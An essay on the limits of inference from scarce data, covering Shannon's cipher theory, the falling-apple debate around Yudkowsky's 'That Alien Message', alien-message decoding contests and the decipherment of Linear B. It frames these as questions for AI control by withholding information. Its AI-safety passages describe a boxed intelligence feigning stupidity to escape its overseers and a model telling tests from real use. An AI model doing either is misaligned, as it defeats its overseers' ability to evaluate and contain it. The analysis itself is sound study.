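# How much a capable system can infer from scarce or indirect data

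## What data, prior knowledge and computation each contribute

Inference is the step from what a reasoner knows to something it has not been told. Scholars have deciphered Linear B, a Bronze Age script, without a translation to work from, and machine-learning systems have learned to translate between languages without seeing any matched pairs of sentences. How much a reasoner can infer depends on the data, what it already believed, and how much computation it uses to combine them.

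This matters to AI safety because several proposals for controlling an advanced AI system work by keeping facts from it. A developer might remove the details of dangerous pathogens from a model's training text, or run the model in a sealed enclosure ("boxing") where it learns little about the people in charge. The system may still be able to infer some facts that are absent from everything it sees, but not others. Information theory gives a fairly exact way to tell which facts it could infer.

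### Updating on evidence

A reasoner starts with a *hypothesis space*, the set of answers it can consider, and a *prior*, its beliefs about how likely each answer is before it sees the new data. According to Bayes' rule, it should update those beliefs by multiplying each answer's prior probability by the probability of the data if that answer were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

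Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gives an example using a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a message by the same number of places in the alphabet and so has only 26 possible keys. Shannon started the message at a random point in a book, which fell in the middle of the word "increases", so the message began CREAS. A codebreaker who intercepts the shifted letters can write out all 26 candidate readings and weigh each by how common its letter sequences are in English. Here are five of the 26, with Shannon's measure of the remaining uncertainty converted into bits (explained below).

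| Candidate reading | 1 letter | 2 letters | 3 letters | 4 letters | 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAS | 2.8% | 3.8% | 11% | 37% | 100% |
| PERNF | 2.0% | 8.2% | 44% | 63% | 0 |
| LANJB | 3.4% | 13% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| TIVRJ | 10.5% | 28% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| ETGCU | 13% | 8.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty over all 26, in bits | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0 |

After three letters, PER was about four times as likely as CRE. The fourth letter favoured CREA over PERN and reduced the ratio to 1.7, because A follows RE about 2.3 times as often as N follows ER. The true reading was never the most likely one until the fifth letter settled the question, so a solver who took the best guess after four letters would have been wrong.

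One *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Twenty bits therefore single out one possibility in 2^20, or about a million, and identifying one of the 26 keys of the Caesar cipher takes 4.7 bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, identifying an answer with prior probability P takes log2(1/P) bits, so a good prior reduces the data needed. If an ignorant reasoner gives the right answer one chance in a million and a well-read one gives it one chance in a thousand, the first needs about twenty bits of evidence and the second about ten.

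### Data with no bearing on the question

Sometimes the data contain no information about the question. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives an example while disputing a claim about how much a superintelligence could learn from a few video frames of a falling apple. If someone has three siblings, and the first is male and the second is female, no conceivable intelligence can do better than about 50-50 at guessing the sex of the third. The sexes of the first two are equally probable whichever sex the third is, so applying Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged.

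The essay treats this as obvious, but it rests on a biological fact that researchers have recently disputed. Harvard Chan School's *Biological sex at birth isn't random, study finds* (2025) describes an analysis of 58,000 American nurses, in which mothers of three or more children had all boys or all girls more often than expected by chance. Lok and Schnitzer (2025), in *Sex at birth could well be a biological coin toss*, reanalyzed the same data and found a more ordinary explanation. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third (42.6%, against 35.4% of parents with one of each), so larger families include more same-sex runs even if the sex of each child is random. When Lok and Schnitzer took the births in order, the next child after two or more boys and no girls was a boy 51.5% of the time, compared with 51.6% for all births.

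The Japanese cohort study *Pregnancy bias toward boys or girls* found a small lean among mothers with more than two earlier children, all of one sex. Roughly 53% of their next children were boys if the earlier ones were all boys, and 49% if they were all girls. Even if that lean is real, it provides less than a thousandth of the one bit needed to predict a child's sex. A superintelligence that used it would still guess wrong nearly half the time.

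Cryptographers create this situation on purpose. Shannon called it perfect secrecy, meaning that intercepting the coded message leaves the enemy's probabilities for the original message unchanged. His smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys. One key turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and the other does the reverse. An eavesdropper who sees a 0 learns nothing about the message, however much computing power they have. The key alone also reveals nothing about the message, but the digit and the key together determine it. An assurance that a document reveals nothing about X is therefore weaker than it sounds, because two documents can each reveal nothing about X separately and still reveal it together. In the siblings example, one family photograph would be enough to supply the missing information.

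### How much text a cipher needs

The data carry some information about most questions, so we can ask how much data is enough to answer them. Shannon gave an especially clear answer for ciphers.

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet. There are 26! ways to scramble the alphabet (26 × 25 × 24 and so on), about 4 × 10^26, so the solver needs log2(26!), or about 88 bits, of information to identify the right one. The *redundancy* of English provides this information. A letter from an alphabet of 26 could carry 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 because its neighbours make it predictable. For example, a U after a Q adds almost no information. The redundancy is the difference, roughly 3.2 bits per letter, which means that only about one in 2^(3.2N) of all possible strings of N letters reads as English.

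Now let the solver try every key on a cryptogram of N letters. Out come 2^88.4 candidate readings. If the wrong keys give more or less random strings, the number that look like English by accident is about

2^(88.4 − 3.2N).

At 20 letters, there are about 22 million false solutions. At 40 letters, the chance of even one is about one in 800 billion. The count falls to one at about 28 letters, where 3.2N equals 88.4. Shannon called this length the *unicity distance*, beyond which only one sensible reading is expected to remain. In general, it equals the uncertainty of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (Lin, 2024) reaches the same formula by treating encryption as a noisy transmission line.

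The textbook estimate of 28 letters is right partly by luck, because it overstates the redundancy of so short a text and overstates the key by a similar proportion. Shannon put the redundancy at only about 2.3 bits per letter, counting patterns that span about eight letters. With the full 88-bit key, that would give 38 letters. But a short message does not use the full key. If only 15 of the 26 letters occur in it, the order of the other 11 makes no difference, so the effective key is about 63 bits and the estimate falls to 27 letters. Shannon's own corrected estimate was also about 27, and trials with real cryptograms put the true figure between 20 and 30.

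Unicity distance can also be used to test a claimed solution. Shannon's rule was to trust a key that makes sense of considerably more text than the unicity distance, and to be highly suspicious of one that makes sense of about that much or less, since the solver may have read the message into the text. *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* (von zur Gathen, 2022) applies this test to the solution that David Oranchak, Jarl Van Eycke and Sam Blake announced in December 2020 for a 340-symbol message from the Zodiac, a Californian serial killer. The unicity distance for that type of cipher is between 80 and 152 symbols. The message is more than twice that length, so the solution is very unlikely to be an accident.

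It had also taken 51 years. Unicity distance is the length of ciphertext needed to determine the answer, assuming that the solver knows the language and the kind of cipher and can search the keys. Shannon counted the kind of cipher as part of the key, so three equally likely kinds add only 1.6 bits, or half a letter of text. Not knowing the language is a harder problem. Shannon thought that for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, the prior probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything.

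A machine that tried one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to test all the scrambled alphabets. Codebreakers find the right one in an afternoon because they never test keys one at a time. Shannon's idealised version splits the keys into ten groups, finds out which group holds the right one, splits that group into ten, and so on, for a total of about 130 trials. This works only where a partly correct guess can be recognised as partly correct, as it can in simple substitution. The work is greatest just past the unicity distance and falls as more text becomes available, so data can to some extent replace computation.

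### Why an inference fails

An inference can fail because the answer is not *identifiable*, meaning that no amount of data of the given kind would single it out. This happens when two answers predict the same data. Shannon's example is a substitution cipher applied to an artificial language in which all letters are equally common and independent of one another. Every key gives an equally plausible reading, so more text doesn't help the solver. Fifteen letters of enciphered English can seem just as impossible to solve, but only because there is too little text, and more text enciphered with the same key would make it solvable.

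Or the prior may be too weak. The data would suffice for somebody better informed, but this reasoner does not know enough about which answers are plausible. Priors come from earlier learning or from design. For years most image-recognition systems looked at a picture through a small sliding window, which built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat a few pixels to the left, and *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* counts such built-in assumptions as knowledge like any other. Language models show how much a better prior can add. Shannon read his own experiments as showing that English stops getting more predictable after about 100 characters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how well four models predict the next piece of text and found the predictions still improving at around 10,000 characters, though poetry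 seemed to level off earlier. That is redundancy that simpler statistics of English miss, and a solver who can exploit it needs less data. (It does nothing for a 28-letter cryptogram, which has no long context to exploit.)

A little more data can correct a moderately bad prior. If a solver underrates the right key by a factor of a thousand, it needs ten more bits of evidence to make up for the mistake, or about three more letters of text. No amount of data can correct a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. The frequency tables behind Shannon's Caesar example evidently gave no weight to an F after RN, so the candidate PERNF was eliminated at the fifth letter. But "turn for" contains that sequence when written without spaces. A codebreaker using those tables would have rejected the true reading of a message containing that phrase, and further text would not have brought it back.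 An answer outside the hypothesis space is likewise ruled out from the start, whatever the data.

The remaining obstacle is the cost of the search. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. Once the string is much longer than the seed, normally only one seed fits, so in principle the string gives the seed away. Yet the output of a strong generator looks like pure noise to anyone without the seed whose computing power is limited to feasible amounts, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out. (That such generators exist is a conjecture, but most of modern cryptography leans on it.)

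Finzi and colleagues contrast this with AlphaZero, a game-playing program that taught itself to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone, without any human games. In classical information theory, a deterministic calculation cannot add information, which would imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The researchers take this as a reason to measure information relative to an observer with limited computing power. Hiding every chess book from a system like AlphaZero would not keep it from learning to play well, because good chess follows from the rules.

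A more capable system can have a better prior or search more efficiently, but it cannot make an unidentifiable answer identifiable. It is less clear how quickly added capability can overcome a weak prior or an inefficient search. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* argues that conclusions have to be built up in sequence, and that a reasoner can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. That seems right, but the essay gives no minimum number of steps and grants that the minimum might be small. Estimates of how much computation a search needs are not very reliable either. Shannon warned that many ciphers had resisted every known method of attack until somebody thought of a new one.

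The limiting case is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The scheme discards programs whose output contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest according to their weights. It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity, which Finzi and colleagues define as the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. No computer can run it, because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish producing an output, but it is useful as a bound on what more computation could achieve. Even with unlimited computation and every computable hypothesis included, a Solomonoff reasoner would still be at about 50-50 on the third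 sibling.

### What a developer can withhold

With an AI system, a developer can hold back training data, inputs during use, or knowledge of the system's own situation.

A model's prior comes mostly from its training data, the text and other material it learns from before anyone uses it. Removing a topic from the training data weakens the prior on that topic but does not necessarily make the facts unidentifiable, because the remaining material may still imply them, just as the rules of chess imply which moves are good.

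Inputs during use are everything that reaches the finished model, including prompts, documents, search results and tool outputs. They correspond to the intercepted letters. A model with a strong prior needs few of them, so strictly controlling inputs does least to limit what it can infer on the subjects where its training was broadest.

A model's knowledge of its own situation includes which model it is, who is running it, what the date is and whether the present task is a test. It can get these facts only through its training or its inputs, so they are not a separate source of information, but a developer may well want to hide them while leaving everything else in place. They take few bits to specify. The current month within a known ten-year span takes about seven, and whether a task is a test takes at most one. Any regular difference between tests and real use is evidence of which one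 the model is facing. If the developer could make the two identical in everything the model sees, no model, however capable, could tell which it was facing.

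## Inferring physics from a falling apple

The claim about the falling apple comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. It is probably the best-known argument that enough intelligence can make up for very little data, and physicists and programmers have since debated it in detail.

### The story and its moral

In the story, stars all over the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star per second as seen from Earth. People treat the changes as bits and soon find that the sequence is very repetitive. The second group of 32 bits differs from the first in only seven places, and after 16,384 bits the sequence roughly starts to repeat. This suggests a grid 512 cells wide, with 32 bits in each cell. The stars stop changing after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks, which gives the grid 256 rows.

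A civilisation with an average IQ of 140 then studies this one grid for ten years and is left with two explanations. The grid could be a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or encode a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. To avoid reading too much into the data, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well their theories predict the other 224. The first 128 bits of a second grid fit small movements in the five-dimensional space but none of the leading automaton theories. A third grid, which arrives after another ten years, shows how the movements are changing and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

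The humans turn out to be living in a simulation, and the senders are rather slow-witted beings outside it. The humans learn the senders' psychology, pretend to be stupid and escape, all in what the senders experience as three days. The humans stand in for an AI system in a box.

Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using the available data efficiently. He accepts that there is a limit to what finite data can reveal, but argues that this limit (Solomonoff induction) is far above anything people achieve. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time, by the third frame. The theory would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not favoured over Newtonian mechanics. He adds that the system might guess it from one frame,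 if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

This claim is much weaker than saying the system would deduce general relativity. A hypothesis under consideration might have a probability of one in a million, and raising that to 99% takes about 27 bits of evidence.

The stronger word has crept in all the same. *SEQ RERUN: That Alien Message*, a later repost on the forum LessWrong, includes a wiki summary in which humanity could "deduce" principles on the order of Galilean gravity from one or two frames. Galilean gravity is only the rule that falling objects accelerate at a constant rate, so the theory is more modest, but two frames are too few even for that. Two positions give one average speed and no acceleration. Three give a single value for the acceleration, and it takes a fourth to check that the value stays the same. (Motion blur might give a hint of the speed within a frame.)

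### What three frames can establish

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined a strong version of the claim. In this version, Newton's law of gravity would be near the top of the system's list of hypotheses after three frames of the apple, and general relativity would be fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. titotal argued that merely inventing the equations would mean little, since a monkey at a typewriter could produce them. This reading goes beyond what Yudkowsky wrote, but the analysis is useful either way because it works out what can be inferred from the pictures.

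titotal grants that the system can decode the images. One frame already rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, markings near its centre have moved further than those near the edge, some have disappeared on one side, and new ones have appeared on the other. Nothing outside the red patch has changed in this way. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions, projected onto a flat image. A third frame shows that motion can speed up. After that the returns diminish quickly, because the twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

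The trouble is how many theories predict the same three frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or attract objects through some unseen property like electric charge. Perhaps objects simply accelerate unless something stops them. Even if masses do attract each other, the force might fall off with the cube of the distance, or not at all. (Einstein took the spaceship seriously: one of the starting points of general relativity is that nobody inside a small closed cabin can tell steady acceleration from gravity.)

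A calculation shows how far a webcam is from separating these theories. Suppose that it takes 30 frames a second, that its 1,080 rows of pixels cover two metres, and that the apple starts from rest in the first frame. Each pixel then covers about 1.9 millimetres. At the Earth's surface, general relativity multiplies Newton's value for the acceleration by roughly

1 + GM/(rc²),

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. The second term is about 7 × 10^-10. By the third frame the apple has fallen 22 millimetres, so the correction is 22 millimetres times 7 × 10^-10, or about 15 picometres (trillionths of a metre). A hydrogen atom is about 100 picometres across.

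| Effect | Distance by the third frame | In pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The fall itself | 22 mm | 12 |
| Gravity getting stronger as the apple nears the Earth's centre | 25 picometres | 1/75,000,000 |
| General relativity's correction to Newton | 15 picometres | 1/120,000,000 |
| The pull of a second apple half a metre away | 0.06 picometres | 1/31,000,000,000 |

The correction makes the apple accelerate very slightly faster, and a very slightly heavier Earth would have the same effect. A system that has seen only the fall doesn't know how heavy the Earth is, so it could not tell the two apart even with perfectly sharp images. Other corrections depend on the apple's speed, but they are over a hundred million times smaller than this one.

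The last row of the table also bears on Newton's theory. Two falling apples accelerate downwards together and do not visibly approach each other, which titotal counts as evidence against the idea that masses attract. titotal estimates that two 100-gram apples half a metre apart in a vacuum would move about 100 picometres in ten seconds. This is about ten times too low because titotal did not divide the force by the apple's mass, but the error does not affect the argument, since a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than another apple pulls on it.

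To keep Newton's theory, the system would have to assume an unseen body about 10^25 times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of metres away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against this. One reader replied that anyone would expect the world to extend beyond the picture, and that planets are a natural guess once you have thought of attraction between masses. The reply has some force, because a prior that favours short descriptions penalises large numbers only slightly if they can be written briefly, as 10^25 can. But "everything accelerates downwards at the observed rate" is a shorter description than Newton's theory, and it fits the frames equally well.

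A still image of grass doesn't reveal the strength of gravity either. A blade's shape depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, and the picture gives neither. If gravity were twice as strong and the grass twice as stiff, the blade would bend in exactly the same way. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for both example pictures in the essay, and the code that made them included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity.

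Physicists separated these theories with measurements designed for the purpose, or with very long records of the sky. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between masses in the laboratory using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate torsion balance, enclosed to keep out moving air. The first evidence for Einstein over Newton came from Mercury. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, or about a hundredth of a degree. (titotal gives 38, an early estimate.) Later, astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity bent their light by about 1.75 arcseconds, as Einstein had predicted. A webcam pointed at an apple would record none of this unless it happened to capture the right astronomical data in the sky behind the apple.

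### Thinking of a theory and confirming it

Some readers thought titotal had answered the wrong question, because Yudkowsky's claim was about which theories the system would come up with. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict something very close to the inverse-square law, so observing that law favours neither. Newton's theory is preferable only if it is simpler. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, and they might seem about as simple to a mind that had spent lifetimes on the geometry of curved spaces.

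titotal replied that the one-line version becomes long when written out in full, and that a programmer simulating an apple would use a constant downward acceleration and ignore both theories. The reader objected that this confuses a simple law with a law that is easy to compute. But Solomonoff induction, the standard Yudkowsky himself invokes, favours the shortest program that outputs the pixels. Running time doesn't count, but the constant-acceleration program is shorter as well as faster, so titotal seems to have the better of this exchange.

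By the end, titotal and the reader disagreed less than when they began. titotal conceded that general relativity is a natural theory for somebody who knows what Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and the evidence that the speed of light is constant. A language model trained only on text from before Einstein would have those clues, but three frames of a falling apple would not provide them. The reader declined to defend the three-frame claim.

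Taken literally, Yudkowsky's sentence is probably true of a system that can list short mathematical theories and has enough computing power to work through them. But then the webcam footage adds very little. Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and such a system could have listed general relativity before it saw the first frame. The frames give it a reason to look at theories of acceleration, but it has to use its prior to choose among them.

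Other readers thought the system should look at the optical effects in a photograph rather than the fall. These include shadows, highlights, refraction in drops of water and the coloured fringes that a lens produces. One suggested that the system could infer Maxwell's equations from the behaviour of light, and then relativity from those equations. Another estimated that the basic laws of physics take less than a kilobyte to write down, while an image can contain megabytes.

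This seems a more promising route than the fall, but comparing kilobytes with megabytes overstates how much a system could infer from a picture. Most of those megabytes describe this particular apple. The system also needs to infer that there is a camera, how it works and what it is pointing at, and a third reader argued that all this takes far more information to specify than the laws of physics. An ordinary webcam also loses most of the useful information about the light. For each pixel, it records only the total light that passed through each of a red, a green and a blue filter, and those three numbers aren't enough to reconstruct the full spectrum.

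### Starting from raw data

titotal had assumed that the system could decode the images, and that step is disputed too. In a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that a mathematically inclined programmer with a decent computer and unlimited patience could get surprisingly far with a single unlabelled frame. The programmer would first notice that the numbers almost repeat at regular intervals, as they do when each row of a picture resembles the one above, and would arrange them into a grid with three values per cell. They would then try a great many ideas about what such a grid could represent, including a flat view of a three-dimensional scene. A reddish sphere between a green plane and a blue one, with a bright light to one side, might describe the data in fewer bits than a flat red circle with complicated, unexplained shading. Distortions near the edges would then give clues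 about the lens, and the colour fringes might show something about how light behaves.

The first step, finding the dimensions of the data, is realistic. *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* (Hutson, 2023) describes a mathematical method that looks for order in a string of bits and could reveal the number and size of its dimensions. The sender can make this easier by choosing a suitable message length. The Arecibo telescope's 1974 message had 1,679 bits, the product of the primes 23 and 73, so apart from a single line it can only form a rectangle 23 or 73 cells wide.

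The later steps drew more criticism. An opponent said that the commenter was relying mostly on human priors, since somebody who has never seen a world has no reason to think of lenses, sunlight or projections. The same objection applies to the story, whose humans begin with computers and more than a century of mathematics and physics. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians would have invented calculus and vector spaces anyway. That is plausible, since a powerful enough system could work out mathematics for itself, much as AlphaZero worked out good chess from the rules. But his answer doesn't explain how the system would know which mathematics describes the outside world.

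The search would also take a great deal of computation. If each pixel takes up 64 bits, there are 1,953 ways to divide them among three colour channels and 39,711 ways to divide them among four. These counts leave out compression, which most image and video files use. Another commenter considered a very compact ray tracer, a 64-byte program that draws three-dimensional scenes. If every atom in the universe tested one program per nanosecond for 100 billion years, they would cover only the programs up to about 45 bytes long.

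The programmer's defender replied that nobody would search blindly. That is surely right, but whatever guides the search is also prior knowledge. The story avoids this problem by giving an entire civilisation ten years per frame. It illustrates what could be inferred from the data, but gives little indication of how much computation a real system would need.

### The 2022 decoding contest

The argument led to an experiment. *Contest: An Alien Message* (2022) gave LessWrong readers a binary file, supposedly forwarded by a friend at NASA, and two weeks to describe the process that had generated it. They were allowed to work together and solved it in two days.

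The file contained 2,095 numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. The program that generated them worked along the list from the beginning and added new numbers at the end. If either of the next two numbers was larger than 2, ignoring minus signs, it added half of the first and moved along one place. Otherwise it added three numbers (their product plus 1, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first) and moved along two. Because 2.1 is larger than 2, the first additions were 0.65 and 1.05, the halves of 1.3 and 2.1. The next pair, −0.5 and 0.65, gave 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

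Participants noticed early on that the data fell into blocks of 64 bits, and that in each block the last six bits were all the same. One tried reading the blocks as double-precision floating-point numbers, a standard way for computers to store decimals. The first numbers were suspiciously round, and several were followed by the same number with the opposite sign. Others compared distant parts of the file and found signs that each new number depended on one roughly 73% of the way along the list so far. Using some of these clues, a participant spotted the halving, worked out the rest of the rule and wrote a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

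This is good evidence that people can find an unfamiliar rule from its output alone. The file had about 134,000 bits and the rule takes a few thousand at most to write down, so there was far more data than they needed to single it out. It also helped a lot that they already knew the number format and that the success criteria suggested a short program would do. The file also contained every number the process had produced, with no noise, whereas a photograph is a noisy and very partial record of what is in front of the camera. The trivial encoding disappointed one participant, and the organiser came to regret it too, though the alien backstory apparently led some people to dismiss the correct format as too human.

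A short rule can be hard to find. The follow-up puzzle *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message* used a program about as long and complex as the solution to the first puzzle, but its creator expected the new puzzle to be extremely hard. The program took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop, so even checking a guess could be slow.

A sceptic from the 2022 discussion later made a test closer to the webcam example, a file of about two megabytes that imitated the output of an alien camera, with seven-bit groups, error-checking bits, a mosaic of colour filters and added noise. A reader recognised a picture of crystallised bismuth after an hour and a half, before fully working out the encoding. The sceptic had not expected anyone to see the picture while still decoding it wrongly. But the reader's shortest description of the file relied on a general-purpose compression program and contained no model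 of the crystal or the light falling on it. The reader already knew what bismuth looks like and had not needed any physics to decode the picture.

Even a message designed for strangers can take a long time to decode. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted a simulated alien signal for an art project, described in ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). 5,000 citizen scientists extracted the message from the radio data in ten days. A father and daughter took about a year to turn it into the intended picture, five clusters of white dots on a black background. The dots represent amino acids, which only someone who already knew some chemistry could have recognised.

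## How Linear B was read without a bilingual text

Linear B is a script that palace officials in Crete and mainland Greece used for their accounts from about 1450 to 1200 BC. The archaeologist Arthur Evans found the first clay tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Nobody could read the signs or knew what language they recorded, and no tablet came with a translation. Michael Ventris, an English architect who studied the script in his spare time, worked out how to read it in 1952.

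The decipherment of Linear B is a better test of inference than the alien messages, because nobody designed the tablets for strangers to decode. It is also unusually well documented. Ventris sent copies of his working notes to other scholars as he went along, including his mistakes, so we can see what he believed before he knew the answer. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) tells the story from those notes. John Chadwick, who taught classics at Cambridge, became Ventris's collaborator after hearing him announce the result on the radio.

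### What anyone could see on the tablets

The fires that destroyed the palaces baked the clay, preserving several thousand tablets, many in fragments. For decades scholars had few of them to work with. Only 120 of the Knossos tablets were in print by 1935. Excavators found about 600 tablets at Pylos, a palace on the mainland, in 1939, but the war delayed their publication until 1951.

Small upright bars divide the text into groups of two to eight signs, which are evidently words. A vertical stroke stands for one, a horizontal stroke for ten, and a circle for a hundred. Pictures of men, women, horses, chariots or pots often stand next to the numbers, so most of the tablets must be lists and inventories.

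Scholars could infer the rough meaning of some words from the signs and numbers around them before they could pronounce any. A word followed by the sign for a man and the number 1 was probably a man's name. Where a list of figures ended in their sum, the word in front of the sum meant "total". Two words that appeared with small numbers after entries for women probably meant "boys" and "girls", though Evans got them the wrong way round.

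Scholars could tell what kind of script Linear B was from its number of different signs, about 89. Alphabets rarely have more than about 32 letters, and a script with one sign per word needs thousands. *Syllabaries*, in which each sign stands for a syllable such as *ka* or *no*, fall in between. Japanese has one with 48 signs, and the later Cypriot script, which scholars could already read, has 54. Linear B was therefore almost certainly a simple syllabary, with one sign for each vowel and one for each combination of a consonant and a vowel. Counting the signs took skill, because the American scholar Emmett Bennett had to decide which shapes were different signs and which were variants of the same one, like A and a.

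### Kober's triplets

Alice Kober, a classicist at Brooklyn College, refused to guess which language Linear B recorded. She sorted the words on 180,000 index cards, according to the Long Now Foundation, and looked for inflection, which in many languages changes the end of a word to show its grammatical role. She found words that came in three forms, two of them one sign longer than the third. Scholars now call these sets Kober's triplets.

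Here are two sets of three, using the numbers by which scholars refer to the signs.

| | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| Short form | 70-52-12 | 03-28-05 |
| First longer form | 70-52-41-36 | 03-28-37-36 |
| Second longer form | 70-52-41-57 | 03-28-37-57 |

In the first word, 70-52 stays the same, but 12 changes to 41 when the ending gets longer. Latin written in a syllabary would show a similar change. The stem of *dominus* ("master") is *domin-*, and its endings include *-us*, *-i* and *-o*. A syllabary has no sign for *n* alone, so the scribe would have to write *nu*, *ni* or *no*. The sign changes with the ending but always begins with the stem's *n*. If Linear B worked like this, 12 and 41 share a consonant, and so do 05 and 37 in the second word.

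Comparing the two words suggests which signs share a vowel. Signs 12 and 05 have the same grammatical function, so they probably share one. The same is true of 41 and 37. None of this requires knowing how any sign was pronounced.

The argument assumes that the language is inflected. Japanese also marks the role of a noun at its end, but it does so by adding a separate particle to a complete word, as in *hito-no* and *hito-wo*. The sign before the particle doesn't change, and the particles need not share a sound. Ventris thought Linear B was unlikely to work this way because its nouns had several different sets of endings, whereas Japanese uses the same particles for every noun.

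### Ventris's grid

Before she died in 1950, Kober arranged ten signs in a small table according to the consonants and vowels they shared. Ventris extended the idea to most of the script. In August 1951 he listed 159 words from Pylos whose endings seemed to change and combined this list with several other kinds of evidence.

Kober had shown that the word for "total" had one form for men and male animals and another for women and female animals. Ventris collected four pairs of signs that seemed to mark this difference: 02 and 60, 12 and 31, 36 and 57, 42 and 54. If masculine words all ended in one vowel and feminine words in another, then the first signs of the pairs shared one vowel and the second signs shared another. He doubted the third pair, but all four were correct (*ro* and *ra*, *so* and *sa*, *jo* and *ja*, *wo* and *wa*).

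Scribes' corrections also helped. One name begins with sign 38 on one tablet, but elsewhere the scribe wrote 38 and then changed it to 28. People who misspell a word usually choose something that sounds similar, so the two signs were probably related. Sign 38 is now read as *e* and sign 28 as *i*.

Signs 08, 38 and 61 were especially common at the beginning of words. In a syllabary, a word that begins with a vowel has to start with a plain vowel sign. Later in a word, most vowels follow a consonant and share its sign, so plain vowel signs are rarer there. Ventris concluded that 08 and 38, and probably 61, were plain vowels. They are *a*, *e* and *o* respectively. Evans had interpreted 08 and 61 by their appearance. He thought 08 looked like a double axe and marked religious words, and that 61 looked like a throne and sceptre and marked royal ones.

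By 28 September 1951 Ventris had arranged about 50 signs in a grid. The signs in each of its 15 rows were meant to share a consonant, and those in each of its five columns were meant to share a vowel. He did not know which consonants or vowels they were. His rows largely match the values that scholars now accept. Of the 13 rows with more than one sign, seven contain no mistakes and another four have a single sign out of place.

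A rough calculation shows how much the grid helped. Fifteen consonants and five vowels make 75 possible syllables. Without the grid, identifying 50 signs means choosing a different syllable for each, which takes about 280 bits of information, three times as much as unscrambling the English alphabet. With a perfect grid, the solver only has to match 15 rows to 15 consonants and five columns to five vowels. This can be done in 15! × 5! ways, so it takes about 47 bits. Ventris's grid was imperfect, so he needed more, but patterns in the tablets had supplied most of the information before anyone assigned a sound to a sign.

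### Finding the place names

The remaining information had to come from outside the tablets, because a grid without sounds fits any set of consonants equally well. In September 1951 Ventris wrote that "some happy accident or intuition" might provide the solution at any time.

Ventris noticed that the words in Kober's triplets were entirely absent from the Pylos tablets (Lyons, 2024, *The decipherment of Linear B*). Words common in a Cretan palace's records but missing from a mainland palace's might be the names of Cretan towns. The longer forms would then describe people or things from those towns. PRI (2013) compares the shorter and longer forms to Brooklyn and Brooklynite.

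The University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process* sets out what Ventris did next, in early 1952:

1. He took 08 to be *a*, because it so often began a word.
2. He took 30 to be *ni*, because a similar sign in Cypriot had that value.
3. He looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which a syllabary would have to spell roughly *a-mi-ni-so*. The word 08-73-30-12 had *a* and *ni* in the right places. If it was Amnisos, 73 was *mi* and 12 was *so*.
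4. The word 70-52-12 also ended in *so*. In the grid, 52 was in the same row as *ni* and the same column as *so*, which made it *no*. Sign 70 was in the *o* column too, so the word read *?o-no-so*. This had to be Knossos, *ko-no-so*.

Other signs could then be worked out from these values and the grid. Sign 41 was in the same row as *so* and the same column as *ni*, which made it *si*. With that value, 70-52-41-36 read *ko-no-si-jo*, a man or thing from Knossos, and the form ending in 57 read *ko-no-si-ja*, the feminine. The second word in the table above read *pa-i-to*, the Cretan town of Phaistos.

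The two names were unlikely to fit the grid by accident. If the readings are right, signs 30 and 52 must share a consonant, 73 and 30 must share a vowel, and 70, 52 and 12 must all share another vowel. Ventris had placed the signs before he thought of the names. If signs were placed at random over 15 rows and five columns, these conditions would all hold about once in 15 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,875 tries. He had many words and quite a few Cretan towns to choose from, so a coincidence was still possible. The evidence became much stronger when the same values produced further names and then ordinary words.

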